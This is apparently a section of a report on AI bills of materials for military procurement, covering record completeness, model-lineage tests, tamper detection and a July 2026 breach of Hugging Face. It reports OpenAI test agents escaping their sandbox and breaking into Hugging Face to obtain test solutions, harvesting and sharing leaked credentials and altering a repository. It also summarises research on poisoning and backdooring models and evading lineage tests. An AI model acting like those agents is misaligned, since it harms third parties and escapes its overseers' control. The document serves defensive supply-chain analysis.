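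The scans of the model's behaviour did much worse. The team used the probabilities that the model assigns to text to look for contamination in its training data. The AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen contaminated item above a clean one, was 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in the control. A coin toss would score 0.5. At a setting meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, the probe caught half of the contaminated items, but its catch rate in the control, where there was nothing to find, was 26.7 percent instead of about 5. The test had only 30 items, so chance could account for much of this. Nathanson and colleagues recommend such probes for deciding what to examine next, "not acceptance testing".

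That is a serious limit for a program office, which has to decide whether to accept a model. The scans would also have missed the main problem in the running example. The framework only recommends naming the base model, its one field on training data asks for a cutoff date, and it has no field for labelling firms. It covers only text models, so an office could reuse its file checks for the vehicle recogniser but not its behavioural probes.

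Radanliev and colleagues kept the list but made more of it checkable. Their software hashes the model, its software environment and its outputs, binds the outputs to the record with a Merkle tree, and signs the whole record. On 25 sample records, their checking software caught every structural error, such as a missing hash or a badly written date. Checking a record's structure took a median of 47 milliseconds, and looking up known flaws took an average of 2.3 seconds.

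Those figures show that checking can take few resources, but most of the checks cover only a record's format. A record that named the wrong dataset in the right format would pass. The sample validator printed in the paper does not require a signature, so an office that copied it would have to add that check.

The team also rebuilt its recorded workflows at four sites and got bit-for-bit identical software containers at three. The deviations arose where a site blocked the outside services that the software used to look up hashes. Military networks often block outside connections, so a program office would need an internal copy of those services, as Radanliev and colleagues proposed for their research sites.

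### The reply from supporters of full records

Supporters of full records accept most of this, but they point out that a test describes one model on one day. If researchers later find a backdoor in a base model, an office cannot use test reports to identify which of its other systems share it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the operational reason for AI BOMs, and adds that a buyer may also need to find out what else a suspect contributor worked on. It cites an attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, that investigators traced to a single open-source contributor whose identity is still unknown.

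Suppose the Army had fielded 300 vehicle recognisers and testing each one for the new backdoor took three working days. Testing them all would take 900 working days. If records showed that 12 descended from the suspect model, testing those would take 36. Engineers would still need the test, but they could use the records to decide which recognisers to test first.

Attestations can serve the same purpose if they include the right inputs. In the example, the developer's training attestation contains the hash of the base model. The office could hash the public copy of the suspect model and search the attestations it holds for a match, even if no supplier had recorded the model's name. This search would miss a developer that had started from a converted or compressed copy, which would have a different hash. A stated lineage would cover that case, so the two kinds of evidence work better together.

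It also matters who holds the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a lighter arrangement in which vendors keep their supply-chain records private and attest that they exist. It accepts this as a first step because buyers could start now without agreeing on a standard list, but warns that vague self-attestation gives vendors too little reason to collect good data. A program office that has the developer's attestations can search them the day a flaw becomes public, while one that has only a certificate that the checks passed must write to every supplier and wait for answers.

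## How complete and accurate the records are

An office can search its suppliers' records only for what the suppliers wrote down. If the vehicle recogniser's record left the base model blank or named the wrong one, a search for models derived from a suspect one would miss the recogniser. Researchers have counted empty fields in the records of tens of thousands of public models, but they have checked whether the entries are true for far fewer.

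### How automatic generators work

Filling in these records by hand is slow, so their completeness depends heavily on software. One tool is the AIBOM Generator from OWASP, the foundation behind CycloneDX. The user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets, and the tool fetches the model card, licence, configuration details and links the publisher has posted. It sorts them into the fields of a CycloneDX file and scores the file for completeness.

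The tool works from the publisher's documents, so information missing from the model card is usually missing from the record too. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that D'Avino and colleagues saw this with a similar tool, ALOHA. They traced 99.18 percent of the missing data fields to model cards that lacked the information or kept it in a section that ALOHA did not match to a field.

Errors in a model's published records can also pass into its AI bill of materials. Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a field called "base_model". Xu and colleagues found that for one of IBM's Granite code models, this field points to the model itself. Software that copied the field would list the model as its own parent.

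Some newer tools collect this information during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reviews several, including AIBoMGen, which captures the datasets, software environment and hashes and signs the result. The developer of the vehicle recogniser could use such a tool for its fine-tuning, but could not use it to observe how someone else had already trained the base model.

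### A count of 97,940 generated records

In July 2026 Erfan and colleagues published the largest test of the OWASP tool described here so far. They collected the details of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, kept those with more than 100 downloads, and analysed 97,940 generated records. The records scored between 46.6 and 68.7 out of 100, with an average of 54.31.

The score is a weighted total of five groups of fields. On average, the records earned:

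- 20 of 20 points for required fields, which cover the file's own format, version and serial number
- 8 of 20 for metadata
- 16.4 of 20 for basic facts, such as the model's name and licence
- 5.9 of 30 for the contents of the model card
- 6.8 of 10 for links to outside material

These add up to about 57, and deductions for missing fields bring the average down to 54. Every record gets the first 20 points regardless of what it contains about the model, so 54 is less impressive than it looks. The model card group, which covers data and training, did worst.

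| Field | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model's name and version | 100 percent |
| Licence | 73.1 percent |
| Datasets | 39.4 percent |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4 percent |
| Technical limitations | 16.7 percent |
| Safety risks | 9.8 percent |
| Intended use | 0 percent |
| Information about training | 0 percent |

Even these shares can overstate how informative the records are. Almost all of the 97,940 records had text in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description, and the rest had placeholder text. A program office that checked only for blank fields would have accepted nearly all the records.

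The zeros probably have another cause, because model cards often state an intended use and it would be strange if none of nearly 98,000 did. The tool may fail to find the statement or put it in the wrong field, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their figures are a good guide to what a buyer would get from this tool, but a poorer one to what publishers have disclosed.

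The counted fields also leave out the base model and the labelling firms, which an office would need to trace a backdoor or a batch of bad labels. The office can therefore learn little from the 54 points about whether it could trace either one.

Publishers who document one aspect of a model tend to document others. Among models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, 49 percent of records listed technical limitations, compared with 7 percent among models with neither. A developer choosing between two base models could use the presence of a paper as a rough sign of how much other documentation to expect.

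### Information outside the model card

Much of the information missing from a generated record is available elsewhere. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues published an audit of 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers. They searched 77 documents, including model cards, technical papers, dataset pages and code repositories, for evidence on 20 topics related to ethical sourcing, such as licensing, privacy, energy use and workers' pay.

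For each document and topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions. The easiest was whether the document mentioned the topic at all, and the hardest was whether it offered something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. The score, from 0 to 5, was the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". Two of the researchers scored a sample of 230 cases without seeing the model's answers. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that a person and the model would give exactly the same score 76 percent of the time.

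The average score was 1.77 when the researchers used only the model cards and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' links. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55 to 34 percent. The OWASP tool found the technical paper for OLMo 2, an open model, but marked the model's energy use as missing, although the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for the initial training. An empty field in a generated record is therefore weak evidence that the publisher withheld information.

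Following links also brings in errors, because a document may describe a different model. Xu and colleagues found several cases:

- The paper on the StarCoder2 models reports carbon emissions for the two smaller versions only, but the largest version links to it and received full marks for emissions.
- A link from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 leads to a paper on an earlier method, DeepSeekMoE.
- The code repositories linked from two older Qwen models now describe Qwen3.
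- One BigCode web page covers both StarCoder, which its developers trained on permissively licensed code, and StarCoder2, whose training data also included code with no licence.

In the BigCode case, a record that attached the wrong description to StarCoder would misinform the buying office about its legal position, even though the description came from a genuine document. Xu and colleagues recommend that each reference in an AI BOM state which model and version it describes.

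The audit found little about the people who do the work, even after following every link. Depending on the topic, 58 to 85 percent of the models had no evidence on pay, working conditions or legal employment. A rare exception was the page for Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, which names Scale AI as the labelling vendor and lists the standards it uses to set pay. This suggests that a company can name its labelling firm publicly, though some labelling contracts may not allow it.

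Licences are easier to count, and researchers have studied them on a larger scale. Stalnaker and colleagues examined documentation, supply chains and licensing across 760,000 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of those chains, at least one item had no declared licence.

Gaps accumulate along a chain even when each item is fairly well documented. If each item had an independent 73 percent chance of declaring a licence, the rate in the OWASP records, all three items in a chain would declare one only 39 percent of the time (0.73³ ≈ 0.39). But these large studies mostly analyse declared fields and links. They do not read the linked documents, so they can count information as undisclosed when it is recorded elsewhere.

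### What the leading developers disclose

A contractor that builds on another company's foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) depends on that company for information about how the model was trained. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for six of them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about the data they used to build their models.

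Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the five largest sources of each kind and the instructions it gave to people who produced data for it. These instructions are similar to the labelling instructions in the vehicle recogniser's record.

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new edition added several companies, some of which scored very low, and made the criteria for several indicators stricter. Still, some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

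Companies that release open-weight models differ widely in how much they disclose. On the index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A defense developer that starts from a DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba model will probably have to write "unknown" in more fields of its AI bill of materials. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may have pushed them to disclose more, though this cannot be determined from the index.

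Wan and colleagues also found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Military testers need this information to build an independent test set. However, the index counts only public information, and a company might disclose the overlap to a customer under a confidentiality agreement.

### Testing a declared base model

A contractor might build on a model from a company that Congress has barred and name a different base model in its AI BOM. The procurement office can sometimes detect this because a fine-tuned model keeps traces of its base model. Researchers have developed several tests for these traces, which differ mainly in how much access to the model they require.

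Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only to send text to the models and read the replies. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess. Then they compute how often the two models choose the same next token (a word or piece of a word):

μ = number of prompts on which the models agree / total number of prompts

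Unrelated models also agree quite often, so no fixed value of μ proves a relationship. The researchers therefore measure the suspect's agreement with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the declared parent only if μ is significantly higher for that parent than for every control.

For example, suppose that the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 1,350. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

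z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 3,000) ≈ 3.9

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20,000 trials. With 300 prompts and the same observed rates, z would be about 1.2 and chance would produce such a gap roughly one time in nine, so the office could not conclude anything from it.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships. But with only four controls, picked at random, fewer than 10 percent of the reported parents were correct on the more varied of their two collections of models. Using more prompts did not fix every error, because the test then began to pick up slight resemblances between models with no common ancestor.

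*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model was derived from another by looking for inherited mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 on which the possible parent confidently chooses the same wrong answer in whatever order the options appear. It prefers questions on which an unrelated model does not make the same mistake. If the suspect model repeats these errors, it probably inherited them. The tester needs the parent's internal scores for each possible answer, but only ordinary text from the suspect.

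Stemma was tested on 770 pairs of public models, 98 of which were related. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8 percent of the related ones, while the older test by Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4 percent. Much of the gap arose because many of the suspect models replied through a chat format while some of the parents received plain text, which interfered with the older test. When every model received plain text, the older test ranked the pairs slightly better overall, though Stemma still identified more of the related pairs at the 1 percent setting. An office should therefore rely on a published error rate only under conditions like those of the experiment.

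Suppose the Army had 300 language models, 12 of them descended from a suspect model. At Stemma's published rates, the test would find about 10 or 11 of the 12 and wrongly flag about three of the other 288. That is good enough to decide which models to investigate, but roughly one in five flagged models would not be descended from the suspect model. The researchers warn against using the scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

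### Comparing the weights

If the contractor has delivered the weights, the office can use a stronger test, described in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The test relies on the arbitrary order of the units in each layer of a neural network, which a developer could shuffle without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models are trained separately, unit 17 of one would resemble unit 17 of the other only by chance. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 still resembles unit 17 of the original, because fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place.

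The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the matches sit in the same positions. Under stated assumptions about training, it gives an exact probability that two independent models would match this well by chance. Zhu and colleagues ran it on all 210 pairs among 21 open models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even on Llemma, which was built from Meta's Llama 2 with additional training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's own. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

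A dishonest developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so the researchers built another that first matches up the units by how they respond to inputs. The new version does not give an exact probability, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one.

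| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Its replies | Its replies | Its weights |
| Access to the possible parent | Its replies | Its scores for each answer | Its weights |
| Sample | More than 600 models | 770 pairs | 210 pairs |
| Related models found | 80 to 90 percent | 87.8 percent | All 69 pairs |
| False alarms | 5 to 10 percent of reported parents | 1 percent of unrelated pairs | Set by the tester, under the assumptions |
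| Developer who tries to evade the test | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered by the later version |

The false-alarm figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the test's positive results and the second is a share of all unrelated pairs. The last row matters more here, because a contractor that lies about its base model has a reason to hide the traces. The error rates for tests that rely on a model's replies cover only models whose developers did not try to hide the traces.

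If a contractor distilled a barred model by training a new one, starting from random weights, on the barred model's answers, Zhu and colleagues' test would treat the two as independent. Tests that compare models' replies may do better, and Stemma's sample includes some distilled models. All these methods also need a candidate parent to test against. If the true parent is a private model that the office has never seen, the office can show at most that the declared parent is doubtful.

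All three teams worked on language models, so their error rates do not apply to the vehicle recogniser. The weights test is the most promising, because image models also have interchangeable units and the base model in the example is public. The reply tests would need more adaptation. Zhang and colleagues describe older methods for image classifiers, such as IPGuard, which checks whether two models sort borderline images the same way. But fine-tuning gave the vehicle recogniser new categories, so its answers would be hard to compare with those of a model for general photographs.

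None of this helps verify the names of the labelling firms or the list of flights. To check those, an office would need invoices, delivery logs or confirmation from the firms. It could start with a random sample. If one record in ten named the wrong labelling firm, a sample of 20 records would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), but the office would have to check the remaining records to find the other errors.

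### From public models to defense contractors

The completeness studies cover public models, and there may be no public measurement of defense contractors' records. The Army never required AI BOMs, so researchers would have had few to examine. Erfan and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to private repositories or companies' internal collections, where most defense models would be.

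Contractors might keep more complete and accurate records than publishers on Hugging Face. A contractor knows which images it used and which vendor it paid, its customer can ask questions, and it risks a fraud case if it knowingly submits a false record. Publishers on Hugging Face often release models free to people they will never deal with. But contractors have trade secrets to protect, and firms several contracts away hold some of the facts. Outsiders also cannot correct a private record, whereas Xu and colleagues could spot the Granite model's mistaken link because anyone can look at that link.

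The public results apply most directly to the base model. If a contractor starts from a model on Hugging Face, the contractor's record inherits the publisher's disclosures, gaps and mistakes. The finding that 39 percent of public records list a dataset is almost no guide to how well contractors record details of their own work, such as the 40,000 drone images and the two labelling firms. An office would learn more by asking a few contractors for records of models they have already delivered and comparing the entries with the training logs.

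## Which kinds of tampering a record can reveal

If the program office had a complete and accurate AI BOM for the vehicle recogniser, it could use the record for detection or for tracing. Detection means discovering a problem nobody has reported by comparing the record with something else, such as a database of known flaws or the file on the office's own servers. Tracing begins after someone finds a problem by other means, for example when an analyst keeps seeing buses marked as trucks. The office then uses its records to work out where the problem came from and which other systems share it. How much the record helps with either depends on what has gone wrong.

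### A library with a known flaw

Records are most useful for finding tampering in ordinary software. In 2026 the security firm Zafran published three serious flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. A malicious model repository could run its own code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, and that they received public identifiers the same month. If the recogniser's developer had used an older version, the office's scanner could have flagged it once the identifiers were public. The same search across every SBOM on file would also have found the other systems with the old version.

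The scanner can find only flaws that other people have published. Zafran reported the first two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, so for about six weeks a scan of an accurate list would have missed them. Radanliev and colleagues add that the tools that compile SBOMs often produce different lists for the same software, so an office may want to run more than one tool.

The office would still have to decide whether the flaw mattered. These flaws take effect when software loads a model, and the finished recogniser loads only one file, which the office already has. But one variant also worked on a copy saved to a local disk, and the developer may have loaded several public models while building the recogniser. The training-stage SBOM is therefore more useful here than the delivered program's.

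### A weights file swapped after delivery

A month after delivery, an intruder replaces the weights file on one of the office's servers. The new file has the same name and size, and it recognises most vehicles correctly. Its hash differs from the one in the record, so the office can detect the swap by recomputing the hash. A check on the day of delivery would have missed the swap, so it is safest for the software to check the hash every time it loads the file.

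In July 2026, AI agents under test did something similar inside OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's technical report on that month's break-in at Hugging Face, the agents replaced the content behind the name of a trusted container image, a packaged software environment that a computer downloads and runs. A later request for the image by name could have fetched the agents' version without warning, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran it. Comparing the image's hash with a previously recorded one would have exposed the swap.

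The check fails if the record is unsigned and the intruder can edit both it and the file. It also becomes less useful if the record is out of date. The model's hash changes legitimately when soldiers fine-tune it in the field or an engineer compresses it to fit a smaller computer. If the office does not record these changes, it will get false alarms, which its staff may learn to ignore.

The office can use the hash to find every server that holds the substitute file, but it needs the servers' access logs to learn who put the file there and a clean file to restore. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, advises teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases.

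### Malicious code in a model file

Nathanson and colleagues scan model files for hidden code and name pickle as one format that can contain it. The popular PyTorch framework relies on pickle. Sites that host models now promote formats that cannot run code, such as safetensors.

If the base model's file already contained malicious code when the developer downloaded it, the hash would not reveal it. The developer would have recorded the malicious file's hash, so every later check would match. If the record included the file's format, the office could refuse all files in risky formats, though most of the files it refused would be harmless. To find the code itself, someone has to scan the file.

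Malicious code in a model file is hard to trace. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which the developer normally saves in a new file, so the code probably stays behind in the old one. The delivered recogniser may be clean even though the code ran on the developer's computer weeks before the developer trained and signed the model. The office would then have to suspect everything the developer built on that computer afterwards, including models with no connection to the infected file. An AI BOM lists what went into a product, but it does not normally list models that the developer opened, briefly tried and rejected, even though any malicious code in them would still have run.

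### Images that a subcontractor mislabelled

In the running example, Firm B labelled the 15,000 winter images and marked buses as trucks. An accurate record would show that Firm B labelled the images whether or not the labels were right, so the office cannot detect the mistake from the record alone.

It can detect the mistake by looking at the images, and the record helps it choose which ones. Even if Firm B had mislabelled only 250 images on purpose, someone who checked 300 of the winter images at random would almost certainly find one:

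1 − (1 − 250/15,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Once the office has found the bad labels, it can search its other records for Firm B, if those records name the labelling firms. When an organisation uses AI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises it to identify its subcontractors as well as its suppliers, and to require an AI BOM.

A random sample works for 15,000 images because a person can look at a meaningful share of them, but it does not work for the training data of a large base model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed why this matters by planting documents that taught language models to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national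 institute for data science and AI.

Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every run with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. One hundred documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison.

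The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of that text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the training set held about 260 million documents, and a person who read 300 of them at random would have roughly one chance in 3,500 of seeing a poisoned one.

Most records of data sources leave out small ones. The EU's template for training summaries, for example, lets providers leave public datasets below a certain size unnamed. An attacker who needs only 250 documents to poison a model can easily stay below such a threshold. Listing every source would not expose the attack either, since nobody would know which of millions of web pages to suspect.

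If researchers later identified poisoned pages, a developer with a hash for every document could look for exact copies in its training data within minutes. A developer that had recorded only "Common Crawl" could not tell whether its version included them. The version and date of each collection are therefore worth recording even when a full list of documents is impractical.

The experiment tested a simple behaviour, and its 13-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of the leading companies. Souly and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They did find a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. All their models handled text, so the number 250 should not be applied to the vehicle recogniser.

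### A backdoor already in the base model

If the publisher of the open-weight image model had planted a backdoor in it, the name, version and hash in the recogniser's record would still be correct, and the office would learn nothing about the backdoor from them.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoor into a model that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained the model on Swedish ones. The retrained model lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on average when the trigger was present. This is one of the closer published parallels to the vehicle recogniser, since it concerns an image model adapted for a different country. The trigger made the retrained model less accurate in general and did not exactly reproduce the original misbehaviour, so testers who looked only for that misbehaviour could miss the effect.

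Naming the base model lets the office trace the backdoor to its other systems, but one model can also influence another through training data it generates. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" language model a trait such as a fondness for owls. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that did not fit the required format, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards.

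Harmful traits passed on in the same way. A student model trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher model gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. The dataset contained only lists of numbers, and neither reading it nor classifying it with other models revealed the trait.

The effect depended on a shared ancestor. It largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let both models start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any given input, the teacher's answer then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. One training step that pulls the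 student towards the teacher's answer changes the student's weights by

s = α JᵀJΔ

where α is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · s = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so for small changes, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student away from the teacher's trait. It moves the student towards the trait whenever the teacher's answer to that input has shifted at all, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

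The researchers also showed the effect in a small image model. They trained a student only on images of random noise, to match teacher outputs that had no connection with digits. The student could then recognise handwritten digits more than half the time. Again, the student and teacher had to start from the same weights.

Later work suggests that the effect is easy to disrupt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that it depends on the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Masking those tokens mostly removed the transfer, and minor changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Data that a developer has mixed, edited and reworded may therefore carry less risk than the untouched output in the original experiment.

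For the vehicle recogniser, the developer might use an earlier version of the model to draw draft boxes on the winter images, or another model to generate artificial snow scenes. Those models and their base models belong in the record, because an office needs to know both to judge whether the effect is possible. An entry that read only "synthetic images" would not show the connection.

### A false entry by the vendor

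If the developer falsely wrote that Firm A had labelled all 40,000 images, the record could still look correct. The office could detect the lie only with outside evidence, such as invoices or an attestation from Firm B. Detecting a false claim about the base model would also take outside evidence, such as a lineage test.

For tracing, a false entry is worse than a blank one. If the field were blank, an office searching for Firm B's work would at least know to ask about this model.

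The record becomes useful once someone has discovered that the developer lied in it, because the procurement office can then list every other record that developer compiled and check those first. If the developer signed the record, the office also has proof of what the developer claimed, which matters in a dispute or a fraud case.

### Finding every system that shares a component

In principle an office traces a bad component by searching its records for the component's name, but a single search is not enough. A record usually names a model's immediate parent, and the bad component may lie several steps further back. Suppose the office has five invented systems on file:

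| System | Base model | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recogniser 2.1 | Open-weight image model 3 | Firm A and Firm B |
| Pacific recogniser 2.2 | Vehicle recogniser 2.1 | Firm A |
| Ship detector 1.0 | Open-weight image model 3 | Firm C |
| Runway checker 1.3 | A different base model | Firm B |
| Convoy counter 0.9 | A different base model | Vehicle recogniser 2.1 |

If researchers find a backdoor in image model 3, the office searches for that model's name and finds the vehicle recogniser and the ship detector. It then searches for those two names and finds the Pacific recogniser, which descends from the vehicle recogniser, and the convoy counter, which was trained on the vehicle recogniser's labels. A third search finds nothing new, so the office has four of the five systems to examine more closely.

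A search for Firm B first finds the vehicle recogniser and the runway checker, then the Pacific recogniser and the convoy counter. This time the office can leave only the ship detector alone.

The office can also use the type of link to decide what to test first. The Pacific recogniser started from the vehicle recogniser's weights, so it could easily have inherited a backdoor. The convoy counter received only the vehicle recogniser's labels. If those labels identified buses as trucks, the error would pass directly to the convoy counter, but a backdoor probably would not unless the trigger appeared in some of the images. To check for a backdoor, the office would therefore test the Pacific recogniser before the convoy counter.

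One missing link can hide several systems from a search. If the vehicle recogniser's record left the base model blank, a search for image model 3 would return only the ship detector. The office would miss the vehicle recogniser and the two systems that depend on it, even though those two systems had complete records.

The table sets out what an accurate record can do in the first five cases, and what is left of its value in the sixth:

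| Problem | Can the office detect it from the record? | Can the office trace it with the record? | What else does the office need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with a known flaw | Yes, once someone has published the flaw | Yes | A judgement on whether the flaw matters in this product |
| Weights swapped after delivery | Yes, if it recomputes the hash | To the affected servers, but not to the intruder | Access logs and a clean copy |
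| Malicious code in a model file | No, though the file format may be a warning | To copies and descendants, but not to every computer that opened the file | A scanner |
| Images mislabelled by a subcontractor | No | Yes, if the record names the firm and its images | People to check a sample |
| Backdoor in the base model | No | Yes, if no link in the chain is missing | Tests for the backdoor |
| False entry by the vendor | No, unless other evidence contradicts it | Not until someone finds the lie, then to the vendor's other records | Invoices, attestations or lineage tests |

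### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts about 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal*. If an intruder altered a popular model there, the change could reach thousands of products. A break-in at the company in July 2026 therefore raised the question of whether people who had built on models from the site could trace them.

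OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents in the test escaped from their isolated environment. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke into its production systems to get them. They got in through a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. This made the servers disclose credentials and later run the agents' code. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of the company's own technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

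Neither company has reported any change to a hosted model. Hugging Face first said, in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". (Spaces are applications that users run on the site.) By 27 July it had reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

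The agents could have done more damage than that. OpenAI reports that one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, and shared the credentials with other agents. Agents also ran code on 41 of the company's production servers. On 13 July they modified a private source code repository and opened a draft proposal to change the code, but the proposal closed without anyone merging or releasing it.

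*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the Italian company noze, confirms the write access but reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. The two accounts are consistent if the review covered only changes that reached released software, which is how the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* interprets it. The post also warns that the absence of an unauthorised release does not prove the agents could not have made one.

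There are good reasons to believe that the hosted models are intact. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which altering other people's models would not have helped them do, and the two companies' accounts mostly agree. There is less evidence that outsiders can check. noze reports that the container images and packages Hugging Face publishes match their expected hashes, but that check covers only the company's own software, not its users' 3 million models. At the end of July, noze was still waiting for independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI later engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, though OpenAI was itself involved in the incident. A buyer without its own records has to rely on what the two companies report.

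A buyer that wanted to check for itself would have needed several facts on file:

| On file | What the buyer could find out |
|---|---|
| Hosting site and publisher's account for each model and dataset | Whether it had taken anything from Hugging Face, and from whom |
| Date and exact revision of each download | Whether it downloaded the file before, during or after the break-in |
| Hash of every file at the time of download | Whether its copy matches other people's |
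| A hash from outside Hugging Face, such as the publisher's signed one | Whether the file on the site is the one that the publisher released |
| Versions of Hugging Face's own libraries and container images | Whether it ran any software that the company later withdrew |

The recogniser's record gives the base model's publisher, version and hash, but neither the hosting site nor the date of the download. If the developer had fetched the model from Hugging Face in March and kept its own copy, the agents could not have altered that copy in July, and a recorded date would have been enough to show this. If the developer had fetched it on 12 July, the office would have had to compare its hash with that of an older copy. A match with a copy from June would show that the break-in had not changed the file. A mismatch could mean either tampering or a new release, and the office would have to ask the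 publisher which it was.

The hash that the developer computed on 12 July is no protection by itself, since it would match an altered file if the tampering had already happened. Zafran pointed out that an attacker could change a popular repository briefly and then restore it, so checking the site afterwards might not help either. The buyer's record of what it received might be the only remaining evidence.

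A search limited to the dates of the break-in may also miss some tampering. Those 14 credentials were already public when the agents found them, so anyone else could have used them earlier to change whatever the accounts controlled. OpenAI describes a separate episode in May, in which agents found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository. An office should therefore search by publisher as well as by date, and treat a model from an account with leaked credentials as suspect even if it downloaded the model in June. It can only do this if someone tells it which accounts' credentials had leaked.

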